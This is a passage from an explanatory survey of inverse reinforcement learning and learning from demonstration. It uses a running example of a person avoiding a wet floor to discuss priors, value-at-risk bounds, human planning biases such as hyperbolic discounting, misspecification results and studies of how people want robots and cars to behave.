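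In a simulation with one round obstacle, the method found the unsafe region even though the failed runs stopped at its edge. It also marked another area as less safe because too few successful runs had crossed it. A formula rated the successful runs by how close each came to the obstacle, so the ratings contained information that a real user's ratings might not. Prabhakar and Billard had planned tests with a wheelchair but had not yet carried them out.

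Failed demonstrations are better for learning where the danger is than how bad it is. Every failed run in the simulation received the same rating of −0.5, so a bump would have counted the same as a fall down the stairs. Users could rate some failures as worse than others, but the information about severity would then come from their ratings, not from the recordings. Nobody should be collecting failed demonstrations of the worst accidents.

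### Priors from language models

Since the five detours leave the prior almost unchanged, it makes sense to choose the prior carefully. People know before watching anyone that a live cable is worse than a puddle, and language models have absorbed a great deal of writing by people who know this. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, use such a model to supply the prior. For a pair of objects φ at a distance d, they define

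viability = P(distance below d | safe, φ) × P(safe | φ).

The first factor reflects how close a person brings one object to another when they are being safe. It came from seven demonstration videos, each between 30 seconds and 2 minutes long, of one person moving objects around a table. Nobody had to demonstrate unsafe actions, such as holding a knife near someone or spilling water on a laptop. The second factor is the prior. ChatGPT listed household objects and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or electrocution.

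In a test of the risk model, 17 people ranked five ways of moving a cup in each of two scenes. The model picked the same least risky and most risky options as the people in both scenes. General vision-language models often disagreed with the people, but these models saw only the first and last frame of each video, while the risk model used the first and last ten. The test also covered very few scenes.

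In a second test, 14 people rated how risky a robot arm's movements looked in 16 experiments. Movements planned with the risk model got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a person controlling the arm remotely, and 13 and 14 for two robot policies trained on about 30 careful demonstrations. This is good evidence that the model plans movements that look safe, but not that it reproduces people's trade-offs, since a robot might also look safer if it kept further away than a person would.

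The model cannot determine whether a penalty is 10 or 10,000. The researchers say their risk values only allow comparisons, so the model can rank water near a laptop as riskier than water near a book, but it cannot show how long a detour either deserves. The designers choose the threshold that turns the values into distances. A prior learned from text also describes people in general, so it would probably treat a wet patch as a minor hazard, and five detours by someone in a plaster cast would hardly correct it.

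### Acting cautiously while the penalty is unknown

A robot that can't find out how bad something is can still choose a plan that would not turn out too badly under any of the likely rewards. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), the robot draws many rewards from the posterior, the probabilities it assigns to them after seeing the demonstrations. For each reward, it calculates how much worse its plan is than the best plan for that reward. A high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, is the plan's value at risk. The robot can look for a plan with a lower value at risk, or ask for more demonstrations until the value is acceptable.

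In one example, a single demonstration made it most likely that red squares were only slightly worse than white ones. The plan with the lowest value at risk avoided red squares entirely, in case they were much worse. On 200 random 9-by-9 grids, value-at-risk bounds were rarely too low and were much tighter than a bound based on the worst possible reward. They became unreliable when the robot overestimated the demonstrator's skill. When the demonstrator chose one action in five at random, assuming a nearly perfect expert often made the bound too low.

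Judging plans by a percentile of their loss can also miss an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a robot on the flooded floor is 99% sure that a wet foot is as bad as 10 steps, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is as bad as 10,000. The dry route takes 54 steps. Going through the water is the best plan in 99% of cases, so its 95th-percentile loss is zero, while going around loses 40 steps. If the robot minimizes the 95th-percentile loss, it goes through. If it minimized the average loss, it would go around, because going through loses 99.5 steps on average and going around loses 39.6. Brown and Niekum chose a percentile so that very unlikely rewards would not dominate the decision, but those rewards may be the ones that matter for safety.

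The prior matters here too. Brown and Niekum fix the total size of the reward weights at 1 and treat all such weights as equally likely. If the only weights are for steps and wet feet, and neither can be positive, this amounts to a strong assumption that catastrophes are rare. After seeing an ideal planner make the 2-step detour on the flooded floor, the robot would put the chance of a penalty above 10,000 steps at about 3 in 10,000, and the 95th percentile of its distribution over penalties would be 59 steps.

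Drawing a single reward sample with ordinary Bayesian methods can take hours in a complex task. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, Bayesian REX, that avoids this delay by learning from ranked demonstrations. It scores each candidate reward by how well that reward explains the ranking, which requires no planning. Bayesian REX produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

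They tested it on Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations and hiding the score. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored zero but had the highest predicted average, 102.5, because it survived so long. The best policy that actually played had a predicted average of 57.6. But the 5th percentile of the predictions was −1557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the one that played, so a cautious robot would have rejected the idle policy.

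In Breakout, a cautious comparison by 5th percentile favored the wrong policy. A policy that scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, apparently because it played far better than any demonstration and reached situations the rankings didn't cover. An idle policy that never released the ball scored zero but had a 5th percentile of 1.0. After the researchers added one ranked run from each policy, the 5th percentile rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. A robot that is merely cautious may therefore avoid good plans because they are unfamiliar, and a small amount of well-chosen information can correct this.

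Rankings can also cover temptations that nobody would demonstrate. A person can say whether they would prefer a 1,000-step detour to a wet foot without walking either route. But this brings back the problem that led designers to use demonstrations, since people may judge a risk differently when ranking routes than when walking them.

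## Systematic errors in human planning

A person may rank the dry route first when a robot asks, then walk through the water a minute later. If this happens on one walk in ten, the robot can treat it as noise, account for it with β, and estimate the person's preferences more precisely as it observes more walks. If it happens on every walk, and the person would call it a mistake each time, the error is a bias because it always goes in the same direction. Observing more walks then makes the robot more confident in a wrong estimate of what the person wants.

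False beliefs can lead people to plan badly, as can the tendency, described by prospect theory, to distort the odds. But people who know the odds and weigh them correctly can still make bad plans, and a robot may mistake their planning errors for preferences.

### A harm that arrives three steps later

Suppose a person can only reach the door by walking through the water. The water takes three steps to soak through a shoe, and a wet foot is as bad for them as walking 20 extra steps. They can prevent it by wiping the shoe as soon as they have stepped in. Someone who gave the later harm its full weight would wipe the shoe whenever that took less effort than walking 20 steps.

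People usually give less weight to what comes later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which means that something t steps away gets a weight of

1 / (1 + kt).

With k = 3, a harm three steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + 3 × 3), or 0.1. The wet foot then counts as only 2 steps in the decision, so the person wipes the shoe only if this takes less effort than 2 steps. A robot that assumes no discounting will infer that a wet foot is as bad as 2 extra steps. If the person's choices are also noisy, they will wipe the shoe about half the time when the effort is 2 steps, and observing a thousand more walks will only make the robot's estimate of 2 steps more precise. On another floor, the robot would get the person's foot wet to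 save them 3 steps.

The mistake is worse for harms that take longer to appear. Hearing loss can take years to develop, so a robot that watched people work without ear protection might infer that they care little about losing their hearing.

Most IRL methods can include discounting, but assume it is exponential, with a weight of γᵗ. A γ of 0.46 would also give a harm three steps away a weight of about 0.1. The two kinds of discounting differ when the person thinks about the same choice earlier. Three steps before the water, wiping the shoe is three steps away and has a weight of 1/10, while the wet foot is six steps away and has a weight of 1/19. The wet foot then counts as 20/19, or 1.05 steps, so the person intends to wipe the shoe if this takes less effort than 10.5 steps. If it takes 5, they will pick up a cloth on the way and then not use it. Exponential discounting is the only form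 that rules out this change of mind.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to deal with such a change of mind. A naive planner doesn't anticipate it, so they pick up the cloth but then leave the shoe wet. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan and wipes the shoe. A sophisticated planner knows they won't use the cloth and leaves it on the shelf, which makes them look as if they had never minded the water. In the paper's example, a sophisticated planner who would gain 30 from exercise that takes 16 units of effort doesn't join a gym, because they know they wouldn't go.

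A robot that correctly models the person as a naive hyperbolic discounter can calculate the true harm from the two limits, because only a harm of 20 with k = 3 gives a limit of 2 steps at the water and 10.5 steps three steps earlier. This works because the model also specifies when the harm arrives and that nothing else matters to the person. Skalse and Abate prove that without such restrictions, for nearly all tasks of limited length, even the correct discount function and unlimited data are not enough to determine how the person would act if they discounted the next step differently. A robot needs this information to serve the person without copying their impatience.

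People who foresee their own lapses sometimes remove the temptation. Someone who knows they won't wipe their shoe might ask the robot to lock the wet corridor in the morning, so that only the dry one is open. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies an economic model of this behaviour, in which a person first chooses a menu of options and later gives in to temptation when choosing from it. A person who never faced temptation would have no reason to want a shorter menu. Milli shows that a robot cannot recover what people wanted beforehand if it ignores temptation. It can learn this by asking them to compare menus, provided they anticipate the temptation. With n options, the number of comparisons needed grows as n² log n, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough.

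### Short plans and old habits

Some people plan only a few steps ahead instead of discounting the future gradually. If a person looks only two steps ahead, a wet foot three steps away doesn't affect their choice. They never wipe the shoe, so a robot that assumes they plan all the way to the door will infer that they don't mind wet feet.

The robot could tell this person from the hyperbolic discounter by watching both of them in thinner shoes that let the water through in two steps. The hyperbolic discounter would then accept slightly more effort, up to 20/7 (about 2.9) steps. The person with the short plan would go from never wiping to wiping whenever it took less effort than 20 steps.

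*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the same mistake in a grid with two rewards. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes for the bottom reward because they haven't considered the top one. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

Habit can make a person look too careful or too careless. Suppose a table blocked the direct route until last week, and a person who doesn't care about water still goes around where it stood. The person would take the same detour on every walk if water were prohibited, so no number of detours can distinguish habit from prohibition. If the designers haven't listed habit as a possible explanation, the robot will attribute all the evidence to a prohibition. Watching the person cross the floor when it is dry would help here too. Habit can also have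 the opposite effect. Someone who has crossed a dry floor every day for years may walk straight into a new puddle they would have avoided with some thought.

One way to describe habit is that the person chooses from fewer routes than the robot assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that some mistakes about which options the person considers do little harm, while the worst lead the robot to infer something close to the opposite of the true reward. Suppose a person knows two equally long routes, one with two puddles and one with a single puddle, and takes the one with a single puddle. If the robot assumes they chose between that route and an equally long dry one, it will infer that they like getting wet.

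### Many planners for the same behaviour

In these examples, the robot could correct its estimate if it knew which mistake the person was making. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, a robot can't work out both the mistake and the preference from the person's behaviour, however much of it the robot observes.

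They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward R into behaviour π, including all their biases. A planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour if p(R) = π. For someone who always walks around the patch, all of these pairs do so:

- They dislike wet feet and plan well.
- They love wet feet and always choose the plan that serves their goals worst.
- They want nothing, and their planner produces a detour whatever the reward.
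- They want only to take the actions they take, and look no further than the next one.

The proof is that for any reward, one can define a planner that ignores it and does whatever the person does. Observing the person on more floors can resolve much of the ambiguity that remains when the robot knows how the person plans, but it doesn't help when the robot doesn't know this. Even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, every pair on the list still fits the person's behavior.

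The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, because one can feed the reward to the planner. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
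2. A few more lines turn the program for the behaviour into a program for the pair "wants nothing and does this". So K(wants nothing) ≤ K(true pair) + c, where c is a small constant.
3. The true pair is probably much more complex than the behaviour alone, because it also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and how large each mistake is.

A program that models a person as wanting nothing can still calculate what they do from the shortest description of their behaviour. That description may include the person's real goals, but the program labels no part of it as a goal.

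The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and that one person's view can change with the order in which questions are asked. They also note that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes, despite many attempts.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity, so someone who dislikes wet feet is barely simpler to describe than someone who loves them and always acts against their own interests. A simplicity prior might still help a little, because in its usual version each extra bit of program halves the probability. If the reversal takes 10 bits, the sensible pair is about 1,000 times as probable. The "wants nothing" pair is harder to dismiss, because the prior gives it a higher probability than the sensible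 pair if the conjecture is true.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the true planner-reward pair could be the shortest program. They therefore limit the claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Simplicity still doesn't identify the true pair if it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude pairs in which one is trivial, but not other odd pairs.

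People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable planning, and that people couldn't have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them will be enough for a robot to infer the rest.

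Very weak assumptions exclude the absurd pairs. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the person who goes around doesn't love wet feet. If people want at least some things beyond performing their own actions, the last two explanations on the list are also wrong.

But picking up a cloth and not using it could have two plausible explanations. The person may mind a wet foot as much as 20 steps, but give in to impatience when they reach the water. Or their attitude at the water may reflect how much they actually mind, and they overestimated beforehand how much a wet foot would bother them. People can agree that the person is roughly rational and dislikes wet feet, yet disagree about which attitude to trust. Designers would have to favor the plan, favor the action, or ask the person.

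### Which wrong models do no harm

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know which errors they can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this question for a robot with unlimited data. The paper counts an inferred reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true reward in the same environment. A stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

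By the first standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of human error. People's mistakes don't have to follow an exponential curve, as long as in every situation they choose the best action more often than any worse one. This applies to the version of the model in which people value each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. The condition separates harmless noise from harmful bias. If wiping the shoe takes 5 steps' worth of effort and would save 20, someone who wipes it on 60% of walks is only noisy, but someone who skips it on 60% of walks has a bias that the model can't account for.

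By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. The penalties inferred earlier from four detours in five varied widely with β, but all were above 20 steps, so the detour ranks above the direct route on that floor under all of them. The theorem doesn't cover other floors, where differences in the penalty could change the robot's choice.

If the robot instead assumes that people plan perfectly, its model is not robust to any error. The model based on the soft Bellman equations is robust to a wrong noise level but, by the stricter standard, to no other error. None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities.

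*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in reverse. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward.

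This is possible because of potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing behaviour. Suppose a robot assumes that people give the next step a weight of 0.99, but this person doesn't discount at all. If the potential Φ is 10,000 in the patch and 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 9,900 to the reward for stepping into the water and subtracts 10,000 for stepping out on the next step. At a weight of 0.99, the two changes cancel, so they don't affect behaviour in the robot's model, and the robot can't use the data to rule them out. For someone who doesn't discount, they make crossing the water 100 steps worse. A potential of −10,000 would make crossing seem 100 steps better.

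A robot would have to infer a very strange reward to make this mistake. If it is learning only one number, the penalty for a wet foot that arrives three steps later, a small error in the discount factor does little harm. When the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the robot assumes no discounting, the robot infers a penalty of 19.4 steps instead of 20. Skalse and Abate likewise note that their negative results may not hold when designers restrict the possible rewards. The theorems therefore give more reason to avoid flexible rewards, such as those a large neural network can represent, than to avoid rewards with a few well-chosen features.

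### When a small error in the model becomes a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the bias. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and tested their analysis on control tasks with simulated and human data.

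According to Skalse and Abate, Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and many of their results also require strong log-concavity. Strong log-concavity means that as the reward moves away from the best fit in any direction, the log probability of the data falls at least as fast as a parabola of some fixed steepness, so a small error in the model can't move the best fit very far.

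On the flooded floor from the last section, the direct route guarantees a wet foot and the dry route takes 2 more steps. Suppose a person considers a wet foot as bad as 10,000 steps, but absent-mindedly walks through the water once in 3,000 walks. At β = 1, the penalty that best fits this record is 10 steps. The model's prediction was wrong on only one walk in 3,000, yet the inferred penalty is a thousandth of the true one. The same error matters much less for a person on the original floor who splits their walks evenly between the two routes, which implies a penalty of 20 steps. If it changes how often they go around by 1 in 3,000, the estimate moves by about a hundredth of a step.

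Changing the penalty worsens the fit steeply when people are nearly undecided about avoiding something, but hardly at all when they nearly always avoid it, as they do with serious dangers. The reassuring result is therefore least likely to apply to those dangers.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems more than one reward fits best, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also criticise measuring error by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. By that measure, doubling every reward is a large error even though it doesn't change which policy is better, and a slight liking for water is very close to a slight dislike of it.

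The same comparison explains Skalse and Abate's other result that almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. People who hardly care about wet feet behave nearly alike whether they like them or not. Mistaking one preference for the other does little harm on the floor where the robot watched them, since they lose little either way, but a person who minds a wet foot as much as 10,000 steps would lose a great deal.

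### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A human bias can make a reward easier to infer if the robot has a correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues gave simulated people various kinds of irrationality and gave the robot the type and degree of each. Some kinds made the reward harder to infer, and others made it easier. They then had the robot assume that every person was a Boltzmann planner with β = 10, both on random decision problems and in a simulated car. This wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did.

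The cloth example shows how a bias can help. Suppose again that wiping the shoe takes as much effort as 5 steps, and that picking up the cloth beforehand takes no effort. The table compares someone who doesn't discount with a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 3.

| A wet foot is as bad as | No discounting | Naive hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Leaves the cloth | Leaves the cloth |
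| 8 steps | Takes the cloth and wipes | Leaves the cloth |
| 20 steps | Takes the cloth and wipes | Takes the cloth but doesn't wipe |
| 100 steps | Takes the cloth and wipes | Takes the cloth and wipes |

The behaviour of the person who doesn't discount shows only whether a wet foot is worse than 5 steps, while the discounter's behaviour shows whether the penalty for a wet foot is below 9.5 steps, between 9.5 and 50, or above 50. The robot can learn this only if it knows about the discounting. Otherwise no penalty explains why someone would carry a cloth to the water and not use it, and the robot will dismiss the most informative behaviour it saw as a mistake.

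### Learning the planner from data

If designers don't know which biases people have, they could try to learn the planner itself. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted or discounted hyperbolically. They replaced the fixed model of planning with a neural network that could imitate many kinds of planning.

Because of the impossibility result, the method needed additional assumptions. In one version, the robot first saw tasks with known rewards, learned how the person planned, and then used the learned planner to infer unknown rewards, much as Reddy and colleagues did with beliefs. In the other, the network started as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the person's behaviour, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational.

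The results were mixed. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong one, but the network only approximated a planner, and using it in place of an exact planner lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Better networks might reduce that loss, but the method would still need the assumptions, and tasks with known rewards are hard to find when the harm is serious.

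### Demonstrators who are still learning

All these methods treat a person's way of planning as fixed, but people get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a robot can infer from someone who chooses badly at first and improves. After each action, the learner finds out how good it was, while the robot sees only the actions.

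They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the person's average loss per step, compared with always acting in the best way, shrinks towards zero. The robot can then learn the best action in each situation by copying the learner's most recent action there. In a task with a single repeated choice, the robot's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most the loss from one wrong action.

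But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better the best action is. A newcomer to the building who gets a wet foot and goes around from then on might dislike a wet foot as much as walking 30 steps, or as much as walking 3,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues can prove more if the person learning the rewards keeps making Boltzmann mistakes while their estimates approach the true values. The robot counts how often the person takes each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies under the Boltzmann rule. Early mistakes distort the counts, but they matter less as the robot observes more actions.

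Suppose a person ignores the patch on their first 10 walks and afterwards goes around it 90% of the time. At β = 1, the later behaviour corresponds to a penalty of 42 steps. The robot's estimate from all the walks would be about 34.5 after 100 walks and about 41 after 1,000. A robot that knew when the person had stopped learning could ignore the first 10 walks and reach an estimate of 42 sooner.

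These guarantees suit tasks in which people can safely learn from their mistakes. People don't learn to avoid a live cable by stepping on it repeatedly, and those who learn about it from a warning sign may never show a period of improvement. The method also requires the values of β and the sum of the rewards over all actions, since otherwise the frequencies determine only differences between rewards.

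### Giving biased answers less weight

Instead of modelling a bias, a robot could give less weight to the choices it probably affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for language models that learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A separate language model judges how likely it is that a bias influenced each comparison. If that probability is D, the comparison gets its own rationality parameter,

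β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k (unrelated to the k in the discounting formula) sets how sharply β falls. The judge assesses the person's answer as well as the question, so a choice that avoids a common fallacy keeps its full weight even when the question was designed to provoke that fallacy.

Lowering β weakens a biased comparison but doesn't reverse it. Suppose three people prefer the biased answer to a question and one prefers the correct answer. If every comparison has the same β, the reward model learns to prefer the biased answer. It learns to prefer the correct answer only if the β of the biased comparisons is less than a third of the β of the correct one. The method therefore needs at least some unbiased choices and a judge that can recognise them.

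Horter and colleagues trained models on data with this 3:1 ratio and also tested ratios from 1:1 to 5:1. They report that their method made the models significantly less likely to prefer biased answers without reducing performance on unrelated tasks. However, they simulated biased preferences by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. Real people's biases might be harder for a judge to spot and might affect some kinds of questions much more than others.

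The method also depends on the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using questions whose unbiased answers they already knew. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. This is reasonable for errors in logic and statistics, because experts agree on the right answer.

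One suggestion is that varying β, which sets how closely the robot assumes a person's choices follow their preferences, could also work for demonstrations. But there is no correct answer to check a person's attitude to danger against. Someone who discounts the discomfort of a wet foot makes the same choice on every walk, so there may be no unbiased walks to give more weight to. If the robot lowers β for all the walks, its estimate falls back on what it assumed before watching. Whoever flags the walks as biased would also have to know that the person leaves the shoe wet out of impatience, and not because a wet foot hardly bothers them.

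## Whether the demonstration shows what the person wants from the robot

Suppose a robot gets past these difficulties and learns exactly how much a person minds a wet foot, how they judge risk and which mistakes they tend to make. It can then predict where they will walk, which is enough to keep out of their way. To carry them across the floor, it also needs to learn whether they want it to walk the way they do.

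### How people drive and how they want a car to drive

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The participants first drove a 9.6-mile track as they normally would. They later returned and rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell participants that one car was replaying their own driving, and changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter from the simulator's controls so that they wouldn't recognise it.

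The researchers scored each driving style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front, how early the driver braked and the speed through turns. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks.

The preference depended on the situation. The difference was significant on only two tasks, a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at an intersection. On a task where the car in front slowed down, several people had driven more defensively than any of the other cars they could choose, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. One participant said a car had left more room than they would have, although the car was replaying their own drive.

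Participants wanted a car that drove the way they thought they drove. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they judged closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. If the researchers had asked people whether a car should drive like them, many would probably have said yes and then been unhappy with a car that did.

The study had only 15 participants, and the simulator gave no sensation of motion. The main test also counted each person's choices on different tasks as separate data points, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants could choose from only four cars, so the results can't show how defensive a car people would ideally want.

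People who trust AI and self-driving cars may be an exception. In a later study, *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, Craig and Nojoumian reported that this group wanted a car that matched their own driving. The group's scores for their own aggressiveness and for the car's did not differ significantly, but that could also happen if the group was small or its answers varied a lot.

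### Why the answers can differ

Basu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control of the car. Distrust may explain part of this preference. Someone who thinks a machine is more likely to crash than they are has a reason to want it to drive more cautiously, even if they consider a crash equally bad whoever is driving. This explanation would fit the Florida result, and if it is right, the preference should fade as passengers get used to a car that drives well. If people instead just dislike having no control, experience should make less difference.

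The robot may also be less skilled than the person. Suppose a wet foot is as bad for someone as 15 extra steps, and walking past the patch gives them a 1 in 10 chance of one. They walk past it, because that is as bad as 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.5 steps and going around takes 6. A robot that carries them is less steady, and has a 1 in 4 chance of dipping their foot in the water. For the robot, the direct way is as bad as 4 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.75 steps, so it should go around instead of copying the person's route. It would choose correctly if it inferred the penalty and used its own chance of wetting their foot, which is a good argument for learning rewards instead of copying actions.

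But the robot also has to account for how skilled the person is. An expert with excellent balance might have only a 1 in 50 chance of a wet foot. They would walk past the patch even if a wet foot were as bad as 80 steps, since 4 + 0.02 × 80 is 5.6. A robot that assumes the usual 1 in 10 chance will conclude that they consider a wet foot less bad than 20 steps. More skilled experts will therefore seem to care less about the danger.

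The person who takes a risk may not be the one who would suffer from it. When a driver overtakes a cyclist closely, most of the danger falls on the cyclist. A recording of the overtaking shows how much the driver minds endangering a cyclist, but not how much room the cyclist wants. Learning that requires evidence from cyclists, however good the inference about drivers becomes.

### Showing the robot where the limit is

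People can get around these problems by demonstrating their limits on the robot itself. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this called SECURE. Users first guide a robot arm through the task by hand. They then show it which situations feel too close to danger, for example by moving their own arm near the robot's. They don't have to demonstrate a collision, because they only need to mark situations that the robot would have to pass through before one.

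A neural network h learns to give safe states a positive value and near-dangerous ones a negative value. It acts as a control barrier function, so the robot checks each action before taking it and accepts the action only if

h(next state) ≥ h(present state) − α(h(present state)) × Δt.

Here Δt is the length of a time step, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For example, if α(h) × Δt is half of h, each action can use up at most half of the remaining margin. A robot with a margin of 4 must still have at least 2 after one step and 1 after two. It therefore slows down as it approaches the limit.

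In a test where a robot cut food next to a person's arm, the robot touched the arm in all ten runs with two methods that lacked this check. With SECURE, it never touched the arm and completed the task nine times.

Yang and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a robot to serve coffee. Each participant then reached for a book while the robot put the cup down. The researchers varied whether the robot had learned the task and the safety limits from that participant alone or from all 12.

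| Task learned from | Safety limits learned from | Safety rating out of 42 | Perceived safety out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | The participant | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| The participant | Everyone | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone | The participant | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 35.3 | 35.8 |

One participant described the personal limits as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another found the pooled limits far too cautious. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the ratings for personal and pooled limits. Personal limits scored slightly higher when the robot had learned the task from everyone, but lower when it had learned from the participant alone. Every version used learned limits, so the study doesn't show how people would have rated the robot without them.

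Demonstrations like these remove the need to infer what people want from the robot based on how they act. However, participants marked the distances while the arm was still, and they may want more room when it moves. The method also learns where the limit is but not how much effort the robot should spend to respect it. If someone marks a wide zone because of a mild dislike, the robot will avoid it as strictly as a zone marked to prevent a knife wound.

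### Demonstrators who are teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may also do the task differently. Suppose someone wants the robot to notice the water, so they walk a wide loop of 10 steps when the ordinary way around takes 6. If the robot assumes they are simply going to the door, it will treat the loop as evidence that something is wrong with the 6-step route. At β = 1, a person who objects only to the water would take the 10-step loop with a probability of 0.018, so one exaggerated walk favours, by about 56 to 1, the hypothesis that the 6-step route is forbidden too.

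The opposite mistake is to assume that someone is teaching when they aren't. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people literal if they just pursue their goal and pedagogic if they choose demonstrations that will inform the robot. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass might walk on either the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so if they stay on the pavement, the grass is probably forbidden.

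The same reasoning applies to the wet patch if both routes to the door take 6 steps. A literal person with no concern about water goes around half the time, so five detours favour a prohibition by 32 to 1. Now suppose the robot assumes the person is teaching. In Milli and Dragan's simplest model, a teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to the probability that a literal-minded robot would then give to the teacher's actual preference. If that robot starts with even odds, it gives "no concern" a probability of 1 after a walk past the patch and 1/3 after a detour. A teacher with no concern would therefore go around only a quarter of the time, and five detours favour a prohibition by 1,024 to 1. If the designers set the prior odds of a prohibition at 1 to 1,000, the five detours raise its probability to 3% for the literal-minded robot and 51% for the robot that assumes teaching.

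Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming they aren't. A literal-minded robot interprets a literal person in the best possible way, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better with that person. The proof assumes that a teacher helps a literal-minded robot at least as much as a literal person would. So a literal-minded robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that wrongly assumes a literal person is teaching. But the 10-step loop breaks the assumption about teachers, because the literal-minded robot would have learned more from an ordinary detour.

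They also tested the idea on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others, the teachers, knew a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The teachers often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles to show what was allowed.

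The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours more accurately than the robot that assumed teaching, even when people were teaching, although the difference was not significant in that case. One reason is that people teach in different ways, and the teaching model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. This explains only part of the result, because the robot that assumed teaching still did better in simulations with the same mix of teachers. A more accurate model of the teachers' actions didn't help either. A model can predict most actions correctly and still be wrong about the few that distinguish one preference from another.

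### Options the person did not have

A person may not have been able to choose the options they didn't take. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

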